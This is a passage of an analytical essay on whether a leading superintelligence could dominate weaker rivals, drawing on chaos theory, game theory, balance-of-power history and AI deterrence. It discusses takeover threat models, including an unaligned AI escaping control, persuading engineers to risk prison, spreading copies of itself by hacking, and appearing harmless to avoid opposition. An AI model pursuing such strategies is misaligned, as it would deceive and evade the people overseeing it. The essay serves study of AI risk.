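| Chief executive, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executive, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executive, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Mayor | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
| Member of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Lawyer or judge | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
| Economist | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Doctor | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |

The heads of large companies earned about three times as much as doctors but scored lower on average. Barak and Edelman argue that if fast and accurate thinking were the key to leading a company or a country, leaders should come from roughly the top 0.1% of scores, about three standard deviations above the mean, but their actual scores are far lower.

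### How well the argument holds up

The Swedish figures are the weakest part of the argument. AI Impacts points out that leaders also need other qualities, such as charisma. If companies have to trade some intelligence for charisma when they choose a chief executive, chief executives' average intelligence score will be lower, even if every one of them would do better with more intelligence. AI developers may not face this trade-off. Readers who commented on Barak and Edelman's essay added that little can be learned about a mind far outside the human range from differences between fairly clever people. A study of professional basketball players might find that height hardly predicts scoring, but that would not show that a player four metres tall would have no advantage.

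The table also contains some evidence for the other side. Among chief executives, the average score and earnings both rise steadily with the size of the company. Large companies may simply prefer candidates with good degrees, but one would not expect this pattern if intelligence did little for people who make long-term decisions.

The claim about diminishing returns is stronger, though it needs a correction. According to AI Impacts, a chaotic future reduces the extra benefit from each gain in intelligence, but it does not make good performance easy, because finding the best rules of thumb and knowing when to apply them is hard. A superintelligence's advantage would then be smaller than one might expect, but not close to zero, and AI Impacts thinks it unlikely that humans with narrow AI tools could compete with one.

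The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy raised a different objection in the discussion under Barak and Edelman's essay. She argued that chaos theory describes systems that keep returning to the same long-run pattern, as the weather returns to the climate, whereas economic output and technology have shown no sign of doing this and have kept growing for a very long time. Barak replied that this growth is the predictable part of the future, which a fairly simple baseline captures best, and that the chaotic part is just noise in the long run. This is a reasonable point about forecasting, but it does not help a laggard much, because everyone may be able to predict that the leader's technology will keep improving without being able to match it.

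Another reader objected that a superintelligence with no advantage in long-term planning would avoid long-term plans and use its superior engineering to break into computers and spread copies of itself. Barak and Edelman's answer, for a contest between an AI and humanity, is that finding a security flaw is a short-term task, so defenders can have AI systems that are just as good at it. These systems might also help defenders write software whose security they can prove.

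That answer assumes that both sides have equally good short-term AI. It does not cover a contest between AI systems in which one side has far better engineers and hackers. Barak and Edelman expected that no single system would dominate the others, but their reasoning supports this only if the tools that matter are widely available.

How much the humans on a mixed team would contribute also matters. Barak and Edelman note that teams of people and chess programs used to beat programs playing alone, but that there seems to have been no major tournament for such teams since the chess program AlphaZero was released in 2017, presumably because the human partner no longer adds anything. Business and politics are much less tidy than chess, so people may remain useful there for longer. One reader suggested that they would also be easier to trust, which would help them find allies. But if AI advice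 became reliable enough, a chief executive who overruled it would only make things worse, and the AI adviser would effectively run the company.

### What has changed since 2022

The part of the argument about how developers train AI systems has aged badly. In 2022 reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions and gets a reward for good results, had achieved little outside games and other simple settings. Barak and Edelman gave a reason to expect it to struggle with long tasks. Suppose each step carries a 1% risk of a mistake that ruins the attempt. A system would then finish a 100-step task about 37% of the time, but it would finish a 1,000-step task only about once in 23,000 attempts, so it would almost never get a reward to learn from on the longer task.

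Reinforcement learning has since driven large gains in coding and mathematics, and AI systems now complete far longer tasks. The non-profit METR measures this by timing human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finding the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's 2025 paper on the method, put this "time horizon" at around 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 model. METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

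The 2025 paper attributes the growth mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes. The calculation about dead ends turned out to be too pessimistic because it assumes that a single bad step ruins everything, but a system that notices a bug in its own program can usually go back and fix it.

A week-long task is still very different from a plan that depends on the state of the world a week from now. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon measures how difficult a task is for people, not how long the AI works by itself. Most of the tasks are self-contained and have answers a computer can grade, and no opponent is trying to make the AI fail. By Barak and Edelman's definition, even a program that takes a human a month to write serves a short-term goal. The new results therefore undermine what they expected of reinforcement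 learning, but not their claim that intelligence helps less with distant and uncertain outcomes.

METR's new tests of judgement fit that claim better. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Success at these tasks, like success at political strategy, is hard to check and therefore hard to train for, though the tests did not measure strategy.

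The size of the gains on ordinary work is also in dispute. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that an increase from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for an AI than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. The technology writer Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates in the style of METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as in Google's. A gap is not surprising, because real projects are messier than test tasks, and the systems may well be improving on both.

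In early 2026, Barak wrote in *State of AI safety* that capabilities were still improving exponentially. This is consistent with his earlier argument, which allowed for spectacular progress on short-term tasks.

### Forecasting and persuasion

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also doubt that intelligence would bring unlimited power, but without relying on chaos theory. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI will change society as electricity did, over decades and largely under human control. They expect AI capabilities to keep increasing indefinitely, but deny that AI would be much more capable than people *who are using AI*, except in a few activities such as chess, where human slowness is a severe handicap. When a real task requires superhuman speed, as running a nuclear reactor does, people automate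 the fast part with a narrow tool and keep control of the rest.

Narayanan and Kapoor think many other activities have a high "irreducible error", the part of a forecaster's mistakes that comes from chance in the events themselves and that no skill can remove. For example, even the best possible forecaster will wrongly guess the roll of a fair die five times out of six. They believe people are already close to this limit in two areas that matter a great deal for power. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

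It is easier to show that irreducible error exists than to show that people are close to it. A forecaster who misjudges an election may have been unlucky or may have missed something a better forecaster would have noticed, and one result isn't enough to tell which. Weather forecasters were far from their limit for decades and kept improving. However, people can test the claim that human forecasters are near the limit by having humans and AI systems forecast the same events, and the results now matter more than the general argument.

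Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves secret capabilities and needs separate study. They also don't try to look beyond the world they describe, in which AI is far more advanced than in 2025 but has not made a sudden leap. Their essay is therefore a better guide to competition between companies than to a war between states with very unequal AI systems.

The prediction about persuasion depends heavily on the words "against their own interests". Narayanan and Kapoor criticise earlier tests in which people had nothing to lose by agreeing with the AI, or were asked only to give a £20 bonus to charity, which many people would do anyway. An AI that wanted to escape human control might have to persuade an engineer to risk prison, and success in the easier tests is weak evidence that it could do so.

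Barak and Edelman were also sceptical about persuasion. They wrote that anyone who has tried to talk a dog into giving up a bone knows that being cleverer helps only so much. One reader replied that he was much better at getting bones from dogs than other dogs are, because he could distract the dog or offer it something it wanted more. This is a good reply, because a persuader does not have to overcome people's interests directly if it can pay them or change what they believe their interests are.

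AI Impacts also expects chaos in the brain to limit how well an AI could manipulate people. An AI that could simulate a person's brain exactly could try thousands of arguments on the copy and use whichever one worked. But chaos would make the copy's behaviour diverge from the original's within about a second, so the AI would have to rely on general knowledge of how people tend to react. This is an obstacle to perfect manipulation, but much less of one to ordinary manipulation, which advertisers and fraudsters manage without simulating anybody's brain.

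Experiments since the essay have produced some evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), Schoenegger and colleagues paid people for answering quiz questions correctly. A persuader, either a human or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tried to push them towards a particular answer by text chat. The human persuaders earned a bonus if they succeeded. Claude succeeded more often than the humans, including when it argued for wrong answers, and the people it misled earned less money as a result. It therefore persuaded them to act against their interests, but the losses were tiny, the participants didn't know they were giving anything up, and the human persuaders were not professionals.

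*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) describes a much larger experiment on what makes an AI persuasive, in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 models. Additional training for persuasion made the models up to 51% more persuasive, while tailoring the arguments to each person had little effect. The most persuasive methods also tended to make the models less accurate. The experiment measured opinions, which people can change without giving anything up, so it doesn't settle the prediction about self-interest. But it suggests that a leading AI could gain an advantage in persuasion without predicting individuals very well, because the same training helped across a wide range of people and issues.

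## The view that weaker rivals can hold their own

Someone can accept that one AI system may far outthink all the others and still doubt that it would rule them. On the third view, a weaker rival only has to avoid defeat, which it can do without matching the leader. It might copy what the leader does, act at random, join forces with other rivals, or threaten so much damage that the leader leaves it alone.

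### Copying the leader

The best-known argument that rivals can keep up by copying each other's strategies comes from AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). Christiano describes people with helpful AI systems competing against an "unaligned" AI, one whose goals conflict with theirs. He assumes that for every strategy the unaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, people with similar resources have a matching strategy that would gain them about as much, and that they can decide later how to use that influence. If he is right, each party's share of influence over the future depends on its resources, and greater cunning gives nobody a lasting advantage.

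The name comes from board games. In the 1940s the mathematician John Nash showed that the second player in Hex can't have a winning strategy. An extra stone never hurts a player, so if the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could place a stone anywhere and then follow that strategy herself. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible.

Christiano built on a theorem that the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proved in *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*. In her games, players divide a fixed total under rules that treat them all alike. Suppose an unaligned AI controls 10 of 100 players and its opponents control the other 90. The opponents split into nine teams of ten, and each team independently picks its moves by the same method as the AI. All ten teams then use the same method under the same rules, so each can expect a tenth of the total, and the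 opponents together can expect 90%. In general, a coalition with a fraction (k − 1)/k of the players, for any whole number k above 1, can expect at least that fraction of the total. The nine teams don't need to share secrets with one another, so the proof still works if a large alliance is easier to spy on than a small one.

But the theorem protects the side with more players, and a weaker rival may not be on that side. Taylor also proved that a minority isn't guaranteed anything. In one version of her game, each player names a number from 1 to 1,000, and the players who named the most popular number share the total. A majority that secretly agrees on a random number will keep at least 99.9% of the total on average. So if the leading AI controlled most of the world's resources, copying it wouldn't guarantee its rivals any share.

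A majority can lose to a minority. Suppose five people each choose red or blue, and everyone in the larger group then pays a dollar to everyone in the smaller one. Two partners who always choose different colours make money whatever the other three do. If two of the three copy this strategy, they make money too, but the third loses more than those two gain, so the three still lose overall.

A laggard also has to know what to copy. Taylor pointed out that in the real world the right move depends on a player's own circumstances, so a laggard can't just repeat the leader's moves. It would have to work out how the leader turns its situation into power, then do the same from a different starting point. In the discussion under Christiano's essay, the computer engineer Wei Dai objected that people can't steal a strategy if it is too complex or subtle for them to understand. Christiano replied that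 they wouldn't need to understand it, because they could ask their own AI to gain influence for them and keep them in control of it. The AI he had in mind would know as much as the unaligned ones about which resources were worth having. This is a good reply for people whose AI is as capable as the one they face, but a laggard's AI is by definition less capable and may not understand the leader's plan any better than its owners do.

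Christiano himself listed several exceptions. The most important is that people may not learn how to build AI systems that do what they want. An unaligned AI would then have a superhuman mind working for it, and people would have nothing comparable. An AI could also threaten to kill everyone, and people might be unable to make an equivalent threat because the AI doesn't share their physical weaknesses. Another exception is that many people care more about the present than the distant future, while an AI might save everything for later. Christiano thought this would give the AI only a one-time advantage, but Dai answered that humanity could still lose much of the future's potential value as a result. Christiano later added that people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

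Some of these exceptions matter less when the leader and the laggard are both states, since both have citizens who can die and who want to live well now. But the gap in ability remains. A laggard can copy a finished weapon or steal a trained model more easily than it can imitate a plan it doesn't understand. Even then, the leader can act before the laggard has its copy.

### Acting at random

A weaker player can cancel a stronger one's predictive advantage by choosing its moves at random. The simplest example is matching pennies, in which two players each lay down a coin. The predictor wins if the coins match, and the other player wins if they differ. If the other player shows heads 70% of the time, the predictor can show heads every time and win 70% of the rounds. If the other player flips the coin instead, the predictor wins half the rounds on average, whatever it shows. This is true even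 of a superintelligence that knows the other player is flipping the coin, as long as it can't foresee how the coin will land.

In 1928 the mathematician John von Neumann proved a general version of this, the minimax theorem. It covers every game with two players, a finite number of moves and exactly opposed interests. Let p and q be the probabilities with which the two players choose their moves, and let E(p, q) be the first player's average winnings. Then there is a number v, the value of the game, such that

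max over p of [min over q of E(p, q)] = min over q of [max over p of E(p, q)] = v

The first player can choose probabilities for its moves so that it wins at least v on average, however clever the opponent is. The opponent can choose probabilities for its own moves that limit the first player's average winnings to at most v.

How much this helps a weaker rival depends on v. Matching pennies is a fair game, but many contests are not. Suppose an attacker can strike a power plant for a gain of 3 or a bridge for a gain of 1. The defender can guard only one of them, and a strike on a guarded target gains nothing. The defender does best to guard the power plant three times out of four, because then both targets give the attacker an average of 0.75. Even a brilliant attacker can't do better than that, but the defender still loses an average of 0.75 a round.

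A defender who can't work out the right odds does worse. If she flips a fair coin to decide what to guard, the attacker strikes the power plant every time and gains 1.5 on average, twice as much as before. The right odds are easy to calculate in this game, but nobody can calculate them for a real war, because there are too many possible moves to list and their payoffs are mostly guesses. A more capable system would probably get closer to the right odds than its rivals.

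A player can also choose at random from the wrong options. In a mathematical treatment of rock-paper-scissors, Dichter and Jiang give the example of a player who chooses rock or paper with equal probability and never chooses scissors. An opponent who always plays paper wins about half the rounds against her and draws the rest. A weaker AI that has overlooked a whole type of weapon, or a flaw in its own software, has the same problem. It can hide which of its known defences it will use, but they may all fail against an attack it hasn't thought of.

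The minimax theorem also applies only to two players. Hughes, Anthony and colleagues (2020) note that research on such games usually looks for strategies that no opponent can exploit, and that this leaves out cooperation between players. With three or more players, two can combine against a third, which may not be able to protect itself by randomizing its moves. If the third player is the strongest, such an alliance is the weaker players' best chance against it.

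### Joining forces

Balance-of-power theory, one of the oldest ideas in international relations, predicts that when one state threatens to dominate the rest, the other leading states will act to stop it, so no state ends up ruling the whole system. Those rivals can form alliances or strengthen themselves at home, often by copying the leader's technology and institutions. The standard examples come from European history, such as the coalitions that defeated Napoleon.

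Most of the evidence for balance of power theory came from Europe, so a group of historians and political scientists tested it elsewhere. They published the results in a book, Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth's *The Balance of Power in World History* (2007), and an article, *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007). Their eight case studies include the Assyrian Empire, ancient India, the rise of Rome and the warring states of ancient China. In case after case, one state came to dominate. In *The Balance of Power in the Balance* (2009), Nexon reviewed four books on the subject and concluded that together they gave strong grounds for rejecting the idea that power naturally tends towards balance.

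Kaufman and colleagues collect several explanations for why coalitions fail or come too late:

- Stopping a would-be ruler benefits every threatened state, including those that don't help, so each is tempted to leave the fighting to the others. Distant states are the most tempted.
- States often can't tell in time who the real threat is. By joining forces against one strong power, they may clear the way for another.
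- The rising power can offer some of its opponents a share of the gains, or bribe officials inside an opposing state.
- Reforms that would strengthen a weaker state usually hurt somebody powerful within it, who then resists them.

Hui (2005) asks why ancient China and early modern Europe ended up so differently after such similar developments, including constant war, shifting alliances and growing bureaucracies. Europe stayed divided, while the state of Qin had conquered all its Chinese rivals by 221 BC. Hui argues that neither outcome was inevitable. If she is right, we can't infer from either history whether rival AI powers would balance one another.

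The leader's behaviour also seems to matter. Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, examined the past five centuries and found that states often allied against the strongest power on the European continent but much less often against the leading sea power. As power at sea became more concentrated, opposing coalitions became fewer and smaller, and more states allied with the leader. Levy and Thompson attribute this to sea powers wanting access to markets more than they want other great powers' land. A leading AI developer that sold useful services and seized nothing might look much like a sea power to its rivals. They might then become its customers and realise only later that they could no longer resist it.

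The United States has been one such leader. In *The Balance-of-Power Theory Strikes Again*, the political scientist Stephen Walt (2026) calls its rise over the past century a partial exception to the theory, because few other states joined forces against it. He now asks whether formerly friendly states are starting to do so, and he blames any such shift on the Trump administration's behaviour rather than on growth in American power. A leading AI that wanted to avoid a coalition would therefore have good reason to appear harmless, as the AI in Bostrom's takeover scenario does.

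Time may be an even bigger problem for a coalition against an AI. The ancient empires took decades or centuries to grow, and their rivals still failed to unite. If the leading system is only a few months ahead, its rivals have to notice the danger, agree on a response and carry it out in that time, or else count on the lead staying small. They also can't watch a model's capability grow the way ancient states could watch an army march. Kaufman and colleagues also note that domination comes more easily when a conqueror can quickly turn what it captures into more power. Captured computers could run the winner's own AI almost at once, whereas a conquered province might take a generation to become loyal.

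New AI developers could enter the contest and restore the balance, as new powers such as Russia and the United States repeatedly did in Europe. AI could also help weaker rivals form alliances faster. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay from the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that funds research on new technologies, suggests that AI agents could find partners, negotiate terms and check that everyone keeps to them much more easily than people can. But the leader could use the same tools to split a coalition, and it would presumably have the best ones. Even a coalition that held together would have to fight well enough for its numbers to make up for its worse technology.

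### Threatening to sabotage the leader

A rival that can't match the leader may still be able to sabotage its project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) builds a theory of deterrence on this idea and calls it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. The paper argues that if a state tries to build a superintelligence that would let it dominate the world, its rivals will sabotage the attempt before it succeeds, and that a state that expects this won't try. Rivals have reason to act whether or not they trust the project's engineers. If the engineers lose control of the AI, everyone is in danger, and if they keep control, the rivals will be at their mercy.

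The possible attacks form a ladder, and a state can stop at whichever rung does the job.

| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages, breaking into their phones |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing a model, secretly degrading its training, making chips fail more often |
| Open cyberattack | Disabling a data centre or its power plant, deleting code |
| Physical attack | Destroying a data centre or its power plant |
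| Wider hostilities | Attacking many data centres, threatening targets unrelated to AI |

Hendrycks and colleagues think these attacks would be very hard to prevent. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and a rival could sabotage it during construction. Insiders and hackers would remain a danger even after it opened. They conclude that mutual sabotage is already the default situation between the AI superpowers, whether or not anyone plans for it.

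This is a more promising defence for a laggard than copying or randomising because it doesn't require great intelligence: destroying a building is much easier than designing a superintelligence. But only states with good spies, skilled hackers or missiles can defend themselves this way. A company or small country that fell behind would have to rely on one of those states to act in its interest.

Critics first doubt that rivals would know when to attack. From outside, a data centre training a dangerous system looks much like one answering customers' questions, and a software breakthrough might not need a new building at all. A rival could act too late if it waits for clear evidence, or attack a harmless project if it acts on a vague suspicion. Hendrycks and colleagues propose inspections, perhaps by AI systems that would examine a site's code and report only whether it complied with agreed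 limits, so that neither side had to reveal its secrets. They admit that such inspectors are still speculative. Inspections would also require the suspected state's cooperation.

Secret sabotage deters a developer only if the developer at least suspects that a rival did it and would do it again. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the outcome of a training run is hard to predict even when the software has no bugs, which makes sabotage easier to hide and reduces the diplomatic consequences. However, a developer who blames bad luck will just try again, so the sabotage only delays the project.

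The more visible attacks risk a war between nuclear powers. Under mutual assured destruction, a state retaliates after an attack, but here it must strike first, against something that has not yet hurt it. The other side may see this as an unprovoked act of war. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* warns that rivals might launch catastrophic attacks merely because they believed someone was about to take over. To reduce the risk, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to say clearly in advance what they would attack and how, and to build data centres far from cities. Clear warnings would help prevent misunderstandings, but would not help much if both sides understood each other and each thought it had too much to lose by giving way.

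The threat also works best before the leader has a finished superintelligence. After that, copies of it might run in many places, and it might be better at stopping attacks than its rivals were at making them. Whether rivals could act in time depends on how quickly an attack takes effect and how soon a defence can follow. Hendrycks and colleagues present the standoff as a way to gain time for better verification and don't expect it to hold for decades.

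### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States never turned its nuclear monopoly into control of the Soviet Union. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that even Bertrand Russell, a philosopher better known for his pacifism, proposed preventive nuclear strikes. The American government instead offered the Baruch Plan in 1946, which would have put atomic materials under an international authority, and the Soviet Union rejected it.

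Reluctance was only part of the reason. The United States had few bombs in the first years, at most a few dozen in 1947, and its planners doubted that these would be enough to defeat a country as large as the Soviet Union. The Soviet army was also in the middle of Europe and could have invaded the western half in response. The weaker side could therefore deter the stronger one without having the same weapon.

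The Soviet Union also copied American work. Its spies inside the American bomb project passed on detailed designs, and the first Soviet bomb, which exploded on 29 August 1949, closely followed the American plutonium bomb. American intelligence had thought 1953 the most likely date for a first Soviet test, and it learned of the explosion only from radioactive dust in the air. A leader that thinks it has several more years may see no need to use its advantage before suddenly losing it. The mistake also shows how hard it can be to judge a secret project from outside, which is a problem for anyone who plans to rely on well-timed sabotage.

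The American atomic monopoly may still be a poor guide to superintelligence, because the bomb didn't help the Americans improve their weapons, build more of them or find the Soviet spies. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a superintelligence would speed up all later military research, so a leader could use its first advantage to gain others. Four years of such a lead might be worth far more than four years with a small stock of bombs.

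### A government stops a leading developer

A state can restrict an AI system without bombing its data centre if the company that owns the data centre must obey the state's laws. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published in Lawfare, calls the result a licensing system in practice, although an executive order that June had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

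To do this, the government needed legal authority and a company that would comply, but not a better AI than Anthropic's. This is a clear example of power that doesn't come from capability. The case is less reassuring about a developer in another country, or an AI system that had escaped its owner's control, because neither would have to obey the Commerce Department. Withdrawing a model from customers also might not stop its developer from using it for research.

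Such a check could even make matters worse for other countries. A government strong enough to take a company's best models off the market may also be strong enough to take them for itself. The company would then no longer be able to dominate anyone, but the government's foreign rivals would have to deal with both its army and the leading AI.

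## Whether control can replace prediction

Several critics of the chaos argument think a superintelligence could dominate its rivals without predicting far ahead, by acting, seeing what happens and correcting course. People get most things done this way in an unpredictable world. The Commerce Department, for example, did not need a long forecast to take Anthropic's two best models off the market.

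### Does the chaos argument prove too much?

One of these critics wrote the essay mentioned earlier, which denies that chaos would stop a takeover. The essay reduces the opposing argument to the claim that planning requires prediction and chaotic systems are common and unpredictable, so any agent can plan only to a limited extent and superintelligence is impossible. Nothing in this argument is specific to machines, so if it worked, it would also show that humans are impossible. But people face the same chaotic systems, such as storms and markets, and have still wiped out smallpox and landed on the Moon.

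The critic notes that people have prospered by finding regularities in the world. A sceptic might reply that they have already found nearly all the useful ones and that only chaos is left, but would then have to explain why this would stop a superintelligence and still allow the further progress that most people expect from humans. The sceptic would also have to rule out every way of avoiding a chaotic system or altering it until it becomes predictable. Without such an argument, the critic sees no reason to assume that little regularity is left to find.

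The critic's answer is a good one to the claim that chaos makes a takeover impossible, but Heninger and Johnson claimed only that chaos limits how good some skills can get. Like Bostrom's comparison with gorillas, the answer is also weak evidence about a contest between AI systems that are close in capability. If the leader and the laggards find new regularities at similar rates, there could be no winner even if many regularities remain to be found.

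### Plans that chaos can't spoil

Heninger anticipated the objection at the end of his pinball analysis for AI Impacts, where he asked how some people get so much better than others at a game that nobody can predict for more than 12 bounces. He answered that experts avoid the bounces by catching the ball with a flipper and aiming it at a ramp that scores a lot of points and returns the ball to the flippers. They score mostly in the parts of the table where they can predict the ball's motion.

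Heninger took this as evidence that chaos limits skill, since even the best players have to avoid it. Some readers drew the opposite conclusion. One objected that the number of bounces was irrelevant, because we would have learned just as little about the highest possible score from a limit of 1,200. Another repeated a claim that professionals can keep a ball in play for days and that tiredness stops them before chaos does. An agent that only wanted the points could also pay a professional to play, or open the machine and replace its chips.

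A third reader applied this to planning. Someone with a superintelligent adviser should ask it for a plan rather than for predictions of unpredictable things, and a good adviser would choose a plan that doesn't depend on such predictions. For example, a government worried about hurricanes could stop subsidising insurance for holiday homes on the coast instead of trying to forecast storms months ahead. That would reduce the damage wherever the storms go.

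The readers seem to be right about pinball, but Heninger adds in a footnote that some ramps release extra balls after a player has used them a few times. He guesses that the designers wanted to bring back chaos because the way experts play is boring to watch. A weaker AI would have a much stronger reason to add chaos, because if the leader does best in predictable conditions, its rivals can gain by making them less predictable.

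### How to hold a chaotic system steady

An agent that can't avoid a chaotic system may still be able to control it. *Controlling Chaos* (Ott, Grebogi and Yorke, 1990) shows how to do this with very small pushes. A chaotic system never settles down, but it keeps passing close to unstable states, which are like a pencil balanced on its point. If placed exactly in one of these states, the system would stay there forever or repeat a regular cycle. The method is to wait until the system drifts near one, measure the error, and nudge the system back.

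The logistic map, a standard toy model of an animal population, shows how this works:

x(next year) = r × x × (1 − x)

Here x is the population as a fraction of the largest possible one, and r is how fast the animals breed. At r = 3.9 the population varies chaotically from year to year. A population of 1 − 1/r, or about 0.744, would stay the same every year, because it solves x = rx(1 − x). Near that value, the map multiplies any small error by 2 − r = −1.9 each year, so the error almost doubles and switches sides.

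Now suppose that a manager can adjust r slightly each year, perhaps by changing the food supply. Raising r by a small amount δr raises next year's population by 0.744 × 0.256 × δr, or about 0.19 δr. To cancel an error e, this change has to equal 1.9e, so

δr ≈ (1.9 / 0.19) × e = 10e

Dubé and Després (2000) give the general version of this formula in *The Control of Dynamical Systems*. If the population is 0.005 too high, the manager has to raise r by about 0.05, from 3.9 to 3.95.

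| Year | Population with r fixed at 3.9 | Population with corrections | Manager's setting of r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.749 | 0.749 | 3.950 |
| 1 | 0.734 | 0.743 | 3.898 |
| 2 | 0.761 | 0.744 | 3.900 |
| 3 | 0.708 | 0.744 | 3.900 |
| 4 | 0.806 | 0.744 | 3.900 |
| 5 | 0.611 | 0.744 | 3.900 |
| 6 | 0.927 | 0.744 | 3.900 |
| 7 | 0.263 | 0.744 | 3.900 |

An error too small to notice at first leads to a population crash within seven years if the manager makes no corrections. A manager who makes corrections has almost nothing to do after the second year and never has to look more than one year ahead.

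Ott and colleagues pointed out that chaos can help the controller. A chaotic system contains infinitely many unstable cycles, so small pushes can hold it in whichever one works best, while a system that is already stable barely responds to small pushes. Dubé and Després made the logistic map repeat every 1, 2, 4, 5 and 7 steps in turn, holding each pattern for 2,000 steps and never changing the map's parameter r by more than 0.1%. They also list early experimental successes with lasers, chemical reactions and irregular heartbeats. Their list of fields includes finance, which they mark as unconfirmed.

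### What control needs

The manager in the example has four advantages that a leading AI might lack:

- **Quick measurements.** If news of the error arrives three years late, the error has grown almost sevenfold by then. The manager would have to move r by about 0.34 instead of 0.05.
- **A good local model.** The manager has to know what a change in r does when the population is near 0.744, but needs to know nothing about the rest of the map. Ott and colleagues showed that a controller can work this out from past measurements without knowing the system's equations. Dubé and Després warn that real systems drift, so the controller has to keep updating the model.
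- **A lever.** Somebody who can count the animals but can't change r can only watch. With a weak lever, the controller also has to wait for the system to come very close to the target by itself, and this can take too long to be useful.
- **No one else pushing.** Small random disturbances do little harm. A larger one can knock the system away from the target, and the controller then has to wait for it to come back.

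Control still requires prediction, but only over the time between measuring an error and correcting it. A fast controller can therefore be fairly simple. One reader of Heninger's analysis gave the example of experimental fusion reactors, which contain extremely chaotic hot gas. Their control systems are not very sophisticated, but they react before the gas can escape. A pendulum will even balance upside down without any measurements if its pivot vibrates fast enough.

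Speed would give any AI system a big advantage over people, who can take days to arrange a meeting, but it gives the leading AI much less of an advantage over other AI systems, which can also react quickly. A less capable system that gets information about its own data centres sooner than the leader does might correct a problem there before the leader could exploit it.

### When a rival pushes back

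Random noise is not aimed at the controller, but a rival can choose the disturbances that do the most damage. In the population example, a manager who can change r by at most 0.05 can shift next year's population by about 0.0095. Suppose a saboteur adds or removes animals after each correction. If the saboteur can shift the population by 0.005 a year, the manager can barely cancel the error each time. If the saboteur can shift it by 0.006 and always makes the remaining error worse, the error grows from 0.006 to 0.008, 0.012 and 0.018, and the manager soon loses control.

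The manager must therefore be at least 1.9 times as strong as the saboteur to hold the population at its target. If the manager could see each push before responding, equal strength would be enough, so seeing the push first nearly halves the strength needed. But a saboteur who is stronger than the manager will still win, even if the manager sees every push in advance.

Survival alone takes less strength. *Controlling chaotic transients* (Aguirre, d'Ovidio and Sanjuán, 2004) describes a game in which a protagonist tries to keep a moving point between −1 and 1 while a stronger adversary tries to force it out. Each round, a chaotic rule moves the point from x to 2 − 3|x|. The adversary then pushes it by up to 4/9, and the protagonist, having seen this, pushes it by up to 2/9. Without these pushes, the point would eventually leave the region from almost every starting position.

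The protagonist can survive forever by moving to one of four safe points each turn: −8/9, −4/9, 4/9 and 8/9. The rule sends each of these to either 2/3 or −2/3. From 2/3, the adversary can push the point anywhere between 2/9 and 10/9, but every point in that range is within 2/9 of a safe point. The same is true on the negative side. But if the adversary is more than twice as strong as the protagonist, it can always win.

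Although the protagonist survives, it can't choose which safe point it reaches, because the adversary's push determines that. Aguirre and colleagues call this "influence" rather than "control". The term also fits what a laggard could hope for on the third view, which is to stay independent without steering the world. But the protagonist starts in a safe place and sees every push before it responds, and a laggard may have neither advantage.

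In *Two-Player Yorke's Game of Survival in Chaotic Transients*, Alfaro, Capeáns and Sanjuán (2025) varied which player could see the other's move. They used the logistic map with its parameter set to 4.5, where the population almost always leaves the range from 0 to 1 if nobody intervenes. One player tried to keep it inside and the other tried to drive it out. With some combinations of the players' strengths, one player could win from any starting point, and with others the winner depended on the starting point. When both players moved at once, sometimes neither could guarantee a win from certain starting points.

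Over much of the range studied, knowing the opponent's move did not change which player could be sure of winning, though it usually let the informed player win with smaller pushes. A predictive advantage might therefore decide a contest between AI systems at some balances of strength but not at others. But these games have only one changing number, known rules and fixed limits on each player's strength. They show that prediction and control can substitute for each other up to a point, but nobody knows where that point is for a contest between states or AI systems.

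A reader of Heninger and Johnson's essay reached a similar conclusion without the mathematics. An agent that understands a chaotic system very well can cause a large change with a small nudge, but others watching closely can undo the change with much less intelligence, unless the nudge reliably disables them. A leader that relies on control therefore has a strong reason to start by disabling its rivals' ability to respond.

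### Von Neumann and the weather

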